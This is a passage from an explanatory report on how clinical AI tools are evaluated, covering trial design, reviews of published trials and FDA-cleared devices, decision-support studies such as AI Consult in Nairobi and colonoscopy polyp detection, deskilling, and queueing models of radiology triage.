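Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose researchers randomize patients, and a quarter of the benefit reaches the control arm, lowering its death rate from 4% to 3.75%. Detecting the remaining difference takes about 9,100 patients in each arm, nearly as many as the clustered trial. The contaminated trial would also underestimate the benefit however many patients it enrolled, a bias the clustered trial would avoid. If users learn something from a tool, randomizing sites may well be worth the extra patients.

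Many trial teams don't calculate the sample size they need. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 trials of AI-based digital health tools and found that researchers had done this calculation in 61% of them.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

Most trials test superiority, that is, whether the tool improves the outcome. But some tools are meant to save work, for example by letting one radiologist read a mammogram that would otherwise need two. A hospital would accept such a tool if patients did about as well as before.

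Failing to find a significant difference does not show this. Suppose a trial has 200 patients in each arm, and eight die in each. The death rates are equal, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a death rate about 4 percentage points lower with the tool to one about 4 points higher. The tool could therefore nearly double the death rate and still be consistent with this result.

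A non-inferiority trial deals with this by setting a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening its designers will accept. The tool passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the arms lies below the margin. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and each arm has 6,000 patients. If 4.2% die with the tool and 4.0% without it, the interval runs from 0.5 points lower mortality to 0.9 points higher, and the tool passes. If 4.4% die with the tool, the interval reaches 1.1 points higher and the tool fails, although the trial has not shown that it does harm.

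Choosing the margin is partly an ethical decision. If the death rate is 4%, a margin of one percentage point means tolerating up to a quarter more deaths. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size, to about 24,000 patients in each arm. Generous margins can also let care get a little worse with each new version of a tool, if each version only has to be non-inferior to the one before.

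If clinicians in the tool arm ignore the tool, patients in both arms get the same care and will have similar outcomes. That makes it harder to show superiority but easier to show non-inferiority. Researchers running a non-inferiority trial therefore need to show that clinicians used the tool as intended.

### Blinding, silent running and software versions

Blinding means keeping people unaware of who is in which arm, so that their expectations do not affect the results. Zah and colleagues found that 64% of the trials they reviewed were open-label, meaning that patients and staff knew who had the tool, and only 6% were double-blind. They strongly recommend double-blinding, but it is hardly possible when a clinician has to read the tool's advice. Researchers can usually still blind the people who judge the outcome, such as a panel deciding whether a patient has had a stroke. Blinding matters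 less for deaths, which leave little room for judgment, than for patients' ratings of their own pain.

Software can also run silently in the control arm, recording its advice without showing it to anyone. Researchers can then compare patients the tool flagged with control patients it would have flagged. Most of the benefit should be among patients the tool flags, so this comparison can detect an effect with fewer patients. But a trial that looked only at flagged patients could miss the tool's main harm, because doctors may be reassured when the tool doesn't flag a patient.

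The software and its threshold should stay the same throughout the trial. If the manufacturer updates the model halfway, the result describes a mixture of two products and doesn't show whether the newer one is better. Because the tested version is fixed, even a well-run trial may describe one that hospitals can no longer buy. Under US law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a manufacturer can get advance agreement to a plan of future changes and then make them without a new submission.

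### Effects that change with use

Clinicians may see a tool's output hundreds of times, and its effect on them may change with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when a clinician first gets the tool. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it on every earlier case. Together they make up the global effect, the difference between always having the tool and never having it, which is usually what a hospital wants to know. The skilling effect is the difference between clinicians who lose the tool after using it and clinicians who never had it. If those who lost it make worse decisions, using the tool has weakened their skills.

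A global effect near zero can hide changes in clinicians' performance over time. Clinicians may do worse at first and improve as they learn when to trust the tool, so training before the trial would help. Or they may do better at first and then lose the gain, either because they accept everything the tool suggests or because they have stopped paying attention to it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the clinicians as well, because the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which of these two explanations is right.

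Habituation is a particular problem when researchers randomize each patient. Wang and Baiocchi analyse a simple model of alert fatigue in which each mistake by the tool makes clinicians less willing to follow it. Suppose the tool advises on a yes-or-no decision and is right 75% of the time. At first, its advice makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to decide as it advises, but after long use the increase shrinks to 10 points. Because the advice is right three times out of four, each extra point of agreement raises the share of correct decisions by half a point (0.75 − 0.25). With the tool in full use, that share would therefore rise by 5 points.

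In a trial that hides the advice for a random half of patients, clinicians see half as many of the tool's mistakes. Their agreement with the tool therefore stays 15 points higher instead of falling to 10 points higher, and the trial measures a gain of 7.5 points in correct decisions, 50% more than the hospital would get from showing the advice for every patient. Such a trial can also underestimate the gain if the tool is usually right and clinicians follow it more as they get used to it, because they see the advice only half the time.

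Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures all four effects. Some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, some gain it at staggered times, and some lose it at staggered times. Fewer clinicians then contribute to the main comparison, which makes its result less precise. In their simulations of growing reliance on the tool, this design estimated the average global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision only when the trial had more than about 175 clinicians, or about 3,700 if earlier use had only a weak influence. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. For a trial of that size, randomizing each decision may give a better estimate of the average effect despite its bias, but it offers no straightforward way to measure habituation or loss of skill.

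Only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the algorithm was removed, although every trial exposed at least one person to the algorithm more than once.

### What a trial result covers

A trial tests a specific combination of model, threshold, users and workflow. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes external validity as whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances, period and workflow in which a system will be used. A result from specialists at a teaching hospital may not hold for a rural clinic with one doctor on duty at night. How far a result extends is a matter of judgment, which is easier if the trial included several kinds of site.

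The result of a decision-support trial does not extend to autonomous use of the same model. Suppose that among 100 patients with cancer, radiologists alone would find 88, the software alone 85, and radiologists using the software 93. The trial would correctly report five more cancers found with the software, because radiologists and the software each caught some that the other missed. If a hospital relied on that result to let the software report without a radiologist, it would find 85 cancers, three fewer than before it bought the software.

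A trial of decision support that finds no benefit also does not show that the software would do badly on its own, because radiologists may have ignored a good tool. Only a trial in which the software gives the result by itself can test that.

### Reporting guidelines

Readers can judge what a trial covers only if its report describes the tool and how it was used. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is a checklist for reports of completed trials, and SPIRIT-AI is its counterpart for protocols, the trial plans written beforehand. Both add AI items to older checklists for trials of any treatment. The added items cover which version of the algorithm the researchers used, how they obtained its input data and handled poor data, what expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and what errors the tool made. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a decision-support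 tool on real patients. It puts more weight on safety and on how people work with the tool, so that researchers can find problems before a large trial begins.

Authors follow these checklists unevenly. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) assessed 19 published trials and found that they met 65% of the AI items in CONSORT-AI. All 19 trial reports described how the tool fitted into the trial setting, but only 12 gave the algorithm's version. Two explained how the researchers dealt with poor or missing input data, and two included an analysis of the tool's errors or justified not having one. Without the version number, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the product that the researchers tested, and without an error analysis it doesn't know which patients need extra care. The checklists concern reporting, so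 a trial can meet every item and still be far too small.

### How many trials exist, and what they measured

Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. Results on the primary endpoint favoured the tool in 70 of them (81%). But in 54% of the 86 trials, the primary endpoint measured diagnostic yield or performance, such as the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 trials, and four groups ran 24 of those. Most of the 86 trials took place at a single centre, and Han and colleagues thought some unfavourable trials had probably not been published.

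The trials were also small, with a median of 359 patients. By the formula for two proportions, a trial of that size would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a benefit even if the tool completely eliminated an outcome that affects 4% of patients. Only five trials tested non-inferiority. Fifty-eight compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, and eight compared software alone with clinicians. Of those eight, three found the software better, three found it non-inferior, one found no improvement and one found it worse.

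Newer reviews report similar success rates. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, included 54 trials, of which 74% were positive. Four of the 54 randomized clusters. The 15 trials of prediction and decision support had mixed results, which seemed to depend on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work. Ceccarelli and colleagues classified results partly by the trial authors' interpretation, which may have made the overall success rate look more favourable.

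Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, assessed the quality of 31 heart trials. The tool significantly improved the primary endpoint, usually a measure of the care process, in 71% of the trials, but only 23% had a low risk of bias. In pooled trials of image-based decision support, patients had about a quarter fewer major events such as heart attacks and strokes (risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96). Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of all their pooled results as low or very low. The 31 trials covered 1.7 million patients, but 92% of them came from one British trial of AI stethoscopes, which found no significant effect on diagnoses of heart failure.

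Many more studies have been registered. Rokach analysed 8,532 of them and found that the randomized share fell from about 33% in 2018–2019 to 26% in 2021–2023, then recovered to 34% in 2025. Small size remains a problem, since 35% of the studies enrolled fewer than 100 people, and few of those could detect a realistic change in deaths or disability.

The number of products on sale has also grown quickly. The Congressional Research Service reported about 1,450 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorization in June 2026, most of them cleared as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. By September the FDA's list had reached 1,614, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

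Several teams have searched the FDA's public documents for prospective evidence, meaning data that researchers collected after planning the study:

- *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 717 radiology devices authorized by June 2024. Manufacturers had tested 5% of them prospectively, and 8% with a human in the loop.
- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices of all kinds. The documents reported prospective data for 53 of them and a randomized trial for six.
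- Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, examined 98 detection and triage devices, 67 of them for triage, and found prospective studies of two.

In the most recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorized by December 2025 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a patient outcome as their primary endpoint. They found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices, which make up 78% of the total.

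These figures are best read as minimums. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open, so they would have missed a trial that a university ran after the device went on sale. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. But even if they missed nine of every ten trials, three-quarters of the devices would still have no trial.

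## Decision support: testing the clinician and the tool together

A decision-support tool affects a patient only through a clinician, who may follow its output, overrule it or never read it. A trial of such a tool therefore tests the clinician and the software together. The two can do better together than either would alone, or worse than both, and the software's accuracy alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

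### Corrections and induced errors

The tool improves a decision only when it is right, the clinician would have been wrong, and the clinician changes course because of it. It does harm in the reverse case, when a clinician gives up a right answer for the tool's wrong one. The change in the number of right decisions is therefore

net effect = corrections − induced errors.

Suppose physicians diagnose 1,000 patients and would get 800 of them right unaided, while the software alone would get 850 right.

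| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone right | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Physician alone wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The software can correct at most 120 physician errors and cause at most 70 new ones. If physicians accept its right answer in a share c of the 120 cases and its wrong answer in a share h of the 70, the number of correct answers changes by 120c − 70h.

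| How physicians respond | c | h | Net effect | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the software | 0% | 0% | 0 | 800 |
| They always follow it | 100% | 100% | +50 | 850 |
| They resist most wrong advice but also much right advice | 50% | 20% | +46 | 846 |
| They follow wrong advice more readily than right advice | 20% | 40% | −4 | 796 |
| They always know which advice is right | 100% | 0% | +120 | 920 |

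Physicians who accept half of the useful corrections and only a fifth of the wrong advice are still slightly less accurate than the software alone. In the fourth row, a tool that is more accurate than its users makes them less accurate. That could happen if its mistakes look plausible and its best suggestions look far-fetched.

The formula counts all decisions equally, but their effects on patients may differ. The third row has 60 corrections and 14 induced errors, so the tool would do net harm if each induced error did more than about four times as much harm as each correction did good. The formula also treats the 800 as fixed, although clinicians who expect help may look less carefully in the first place.

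### Wrong advice accepted

Automation bias raises the number of errors that a tool induces. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

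These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that even experts are susceptible to automation bias, but it does not show how often that bias causes errors in a real clinic.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark an abnormality. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases on which the AI failed, but this comparison has an unaided baseline.

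Outside the laboratory, clinicians have sometimes treated patients on the basis of a computer's error. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert. Physicians may miss such errors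 because checking advice takes nearly as much knowledge as doing without it.

### Right advice ignored

Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model had a higher AUC than 78% of them, but using it did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction had high confidence, while uncertain predictions made performance worse.

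Alert fatigue is a common reason clinicians ignore good advice. When they get many useless alerts, they stop paying attention to them, including the few that matter. At the University of Michigan, about seven in eight alerts from the first Epic sepsis model were false, so a nurse who dismissed every one would usually have been right. Raising the alert threshold reduces interruptions but also removes some of the corrections the tool could have prompted.

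Telling clinicians to trust a tool more is a crude remedy because it tends to raise both c and h. In the example above, raising each by 10 percentage points would add 12 corrections and 7 induced errors. That net gain is small, and a less accurate tool would produce a net loss. Clinicians benefit much more from being able to tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice.

### Language models and written cases

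A language model's argument for a diagnosis is harder to check than a box drawn around a spot on an image. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model could evidently have helped the physicians more than it did. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

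Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve the exchange between physician and model, rather than the model itself, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They used the same cases and scoring, and instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, list their disagreements and criticize both. Of 70 US physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before forming their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

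Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% using conventional resources such as search engines and medical references. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract's figure of 90% appears to be the median). Scores did not differ significantly overall between the two orders, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI answered first.

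The 75% is the score for the first answers of the 43 physicians who later saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate control arm. Their 6.8-point gain may therefore come partly from reconsidering the case, which might have helped even without AI. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first answered only once, so a second look can't explain their 9.9-point gain.

When physicians answer first, researchers can see what the AI changed. After physicians saw its analysis, their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (The published counts add up to 147, but the arm had 146 cases.) The rises total 102 points and the falls 13, so physicians lost about one point for every eight they gained.

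The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already received the physician's answer, but in only 3% when it answered first, even though it was told to analyse the case independently. A second opinion from a model that has read the first may add less than it seems to.

### A certified tool that saved time

ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified for sale in Europe for medical use. In the trial, 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease, with or without the tool (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026). Physicians in the control arm could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's listing on Veeva.

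Physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. Both arms started with similar unaided scores, 22.2% and 23.3% according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), so looking things up helped about equally with either method. But physicians with the tool took an average of 94 seconds per case, and those without it took 206.

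ALLIANCE does not establish that the tool preserved diagnostic accuracy. If it did, a hospital might well buy it for halving the time a diagnosis takes. With about 123 answers in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from roughly 14 percentage points worse with the tool to 10 points better. The interval would probably be wider if it accounted for each physician having answered three times. A non-inferiority trial with any reasonable margin would need far more physicians and cases. All three cases were also unusual diseases from published reports, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

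In the tool arm, physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. The tool alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so it could correct few mistakes, and the researchers found signs that physicians relied on it too much. An overconfident physician may skip the test that would have exposed a mistake, and a trial with written cases can't measure that harm.

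Other trials have found larger gains in accuracy, though not always in speed. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found that students were more accurate with a language model but took longer. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. On a 100-point scale of how fully a plan met experts' requirements, physicians scored 53 unaided, 61 with a reference search and 66 with an AI tool. The tool alone scored 19 points higher than physicians using it.

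### AI Consult in Nairobi

Studies that use written cases can't show whether patients recover. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that followed real patients in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, run by the private provider Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see the patients and often have no senior colleague to consult.

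The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse what the officer entered in the patient's record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical concern, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version that worked only when a clinician pressed a button, but the trial version ran automatically. Officers could ignore its advice. Kenya's device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, and US law also exempts some decision support from device regulation.

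To limit contamination, the researchers randomized 103 clinical officers instead of patients, 52 to have the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned escalation to emergency or higher-level care, and adverse or safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' officers had the tool.

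**Results for patients.** Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two arms had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool arm and 401 to the control arm, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the tool arm, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the reduction in adjusted odds.

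The analysis also left out 254 visits in which staff had departed from the protocol in ways that could mix up the arms, so it was not a strict intention-to-treat analysis, although the paper uses that label. The exclusions were nearly equal in the two arms (130 and 124), so they are unlikely to have changed the result much.

The trial had enough patients to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice. It estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least in clinics like these, which already audited their care regularly. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, based on the sample-size formula given earlier and the trial's design effect of 1.5. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that studying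 rarer events, such as hospitalization and death, would take more than 100,000.

The panel also reviewed 2,000 patient records for quality of care. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients got the right antibiotics or in how officers managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

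The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that much of the potential benefit was lost because officers did not fully act on sound advice. The panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. It had rated only 82 pieces of advice less favourably, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice it had approved. Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model would improve the advice but would not by itself make officers act on it.

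**Harms.** The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospitalizations and six deaths to the tool. In the analysed groups, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it were hospitalized or died. These numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

An earlier study by Penda Health and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It studied AI Consult as a safety net for the same network's clinicians. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex. Many errors in primary care do no lasting damage because the patient would recover anyway, so a reduction of this size could easily leave the rate of treatment failure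 almost unchanged.

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and can remove growths called polyps as they find them. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software draws a box around suspected polyps on the live video. Researchers have run more trials of this use of clinical AI than of almost any other.

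The software increases detection in many of these trials. Sánchez cites one with 685 patients, in which the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it, and another with 1,058 patients, in which the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. In the smaller trial, the gain was mostly in adenomas under 10 millimetres.

Doctors disagree about how much this matters to patients. Supporters of the software point out that patients of endoscopists with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But those endoscopists may also be more careful in other ways, such as cleaning the bowel wall better and inspecting it for longer. Software that mainly helps find tiny adenomas might not give the same protection. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that long-term studies of deaths are lacking, and that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic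 polyps, which are usually harmless. Each removal costs money and may worry the patient, and finding more small adenomas can also lead to more frequent colonoscopies.

Guideline panels have reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2025 a panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software, while an American Gastroenterological Association panel made no recommendation for or against it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, for evidence on whether higher detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

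The gain in detection may depend on the doctor's experience. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with CADe. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. It did not rise among the six experienced doctors (28.3% before and 26.7% with the software). Pedersen and colleagues also cite a randomized trial and a meta-analysis of non-randomized studies that found no benefit in everyday practice.

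### Loss of skill

Clinicians who get used to a tool may perform worse without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before or the three months after their centre introduced CADe. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

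A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained after statistical adjustment. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Doctors might also have used the software for the patients they thought most likely to have polyps, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the rest.

The Norwegian study found no lasting loss in polyp detection. After the software was removed, experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 27.2% of colonoscopies, close to the original 28.3%. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3%, but adjusting for which doctor performed each procedure removed nearly all of that increase (odds ratio 1.03). The doctors who did most of the procedures in the last phase had tended to find more polyps from the start. Some of the less experienced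 doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a moderate loss or gain.

The two results can both be true. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the software had been removed. Doctors may look less actively while they often have AI help, then recover the habit once the help stops. AI could have a different effect during early training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

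If the Polish fall is real, it could also cause trials that randomize patients to overstate the software's benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they use the software. Once they start using it for some patients, they find adenomas in 30% of those patients but only 22% of the others. A trial that switches the software on for a random half of their patients would report a gain of 8 percentage points, but the detection rate with the software would be only 2 points higher than before the hospital bought it.

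### What a decision-support trial has to measure

Patient outcomes matter most, but they can't by themselves explain why a trial found no benefit. The tool may have had nothing to add, clinicians may have ignored good advice, or the errors the tool caused may have offset the ones it corrected. A hospital would drop the tool in the first case, change how the tool presents advice in the second, and look for ways to help clinicians recognize its mistakes in the third.

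To count induced errors, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided alone. They can ask for a provisional answer before showing the output, as Everett and colleagues did for 43 of their physicians. This slows clinicians down and may make them think harder, so for a fair comparison, clinicians in the control arm should record a provisional answer too. Alternatively, researchers can run the software silently in the control arm, identify the patients for whom its advice was wrong, and compare how often clinicians made the same mistake with and without seeing the advice. Wrong advice may be rare, so this takes many patients. Simulations with planted errors are quicker and put no patient at risk, but clinicians may behave differently when nothing is at stake.

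Trials need to measure how often physicians follow the software when it is right and, separately, how often they follow it when it is wrong. In the example of 1,000 patients, either the physician or the software is right, but not both, in 190 cases. Suppose two groups of physicians each switch to the software's answer in 76 of those cases. A trial that reported only how often physicians followed the software would show no difference between the groups. In the first group, however, 70 switches correct a mistake and 6 introduce one, for a net gain of 64 right decisions. In the second, 36 correct a mistake and 40 introduce one, for a net loss of 4.

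Finally, a trial should measure clinicians' performance after the tool is withdrawn. The design that Wang and Baiocchi propose does this and follows a control group over the same months, which avoids the main weakness of both colonoscopy studies. Testing soon after withdrawal and again some months later would show whether any loss of skill is temporary. Even a temporary loss matters because a hospital's software may fail suddenly, leaving staff to work unaided before their skills recover.

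## Triage that changes the order of reading

Triage software leaves every scan in the queue, as the US definition of computer-aided triage (CADt) requires, and changes only the order in which radiologists read the scans. Because it doesn't give radiologists any more time, reading flagged scans sooner makes other scans wait longer. How much sooner the flagged scans are read depends mainly on how busy the radiologists are. Whether an earlier reading helps anyone recover depends on what the hospital does after the report.

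### A queue with one radiologist

Thompson and colleagues, who work at the FDA, modelled the reading list with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their simplest model, one radiologist reads every scan. Scans arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and reading times vary randomly around an average. If a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist switches to it and returns to the unflagged scan later.

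Suppose reads take 5 minutes on average and nine scans arrive per hour. The radiologist then has 45 minutes of work per hour and is busy 75% of the time. A queue still forms, because scans sometimes arrive close together. Let T be the average reading time and ρ the share of time the radiologist is busy. The probability that a new scan finds n others waiting or being read is ρⁿ(1 − ρ), so on average it finds ρ/(1 − ρ) of them, which is three here. At 5 minutes each, the average wait is

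W = T × ρ/(1 − ρ) = 5 × 0.75/0.25 = 15 minutes.

Now suppose the hospital adds software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients have the disease. The software correctly flags 9% of all scans and wrongly flags another 9%. Reading this 18% takes up 13.5% of the radiologist's time (0.18 × 0.75), a share written ρ₊. Flagged scans wait only for one another, so the same formula applies with ρ₊ in place of ρ:

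W₊ = T × ρ₊/(1 − ρ₊) = 5 × 0.135/0.865 ≈ 0.8 minutes.

An unflagged scan still has 15 minutes of work ahead of it on average, and it needs 5 minutes of reading itself. But newly flagged scans keep taking 13.5% of the radiologist's time, so those 20 minutes of work take 20/0.865, or 23.1 minutes. Subtracting the scan's own reading time gives its wait, including any time it spends half read:

W₋ = (W + T)/(1 − ρ₊) − T = 20/0.865 − 5 ≈ 18.1 minutes.

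Thompson and colleagues calculated this second wait numerically, because their method also covers more complicated departments. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give a formula that is equivalent to this one when all reading times have the same average. (They list it under the rule that the radiologist finishes the current scan first, but it describes interruption.)

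Patients with the disease get the short wait if the software flags them and the long wait if it misses them:

average wait of ill patients = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋ = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 18.1 ≈ 2.5 minutes.

On average, ill patients therefore wait 12.5 minutes less than before, but the one in ten whom the software misses wait about 3 minutes longer. People without the disease wait 16.4 minutes on average, 1.4 minutes longer than before. The average over all patients is still 15 minutes.

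### When triage saves time

The same software saves very different amounts of time in quiet and busy departments.

| Scans per hour | Wait without triage (min) | Flagged (min) | Unflagged (min) | Average for ill patients (min) | Time saved for ill patients (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 1.0 | 66.9 | 7.6 | 47.4 |

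At 3.6 scans per hour, even perfect software could save ill patients no more than 2.1 minutes. At 11 per hour, the radiologist is busy 92% of the time and triage saves ill patients 45 minutes, but those the software misses wait 12 minutes longer. A trial in a well-staffed hospital by day is therefore weak evidence of how the same product would perform in an understaffed one at night.

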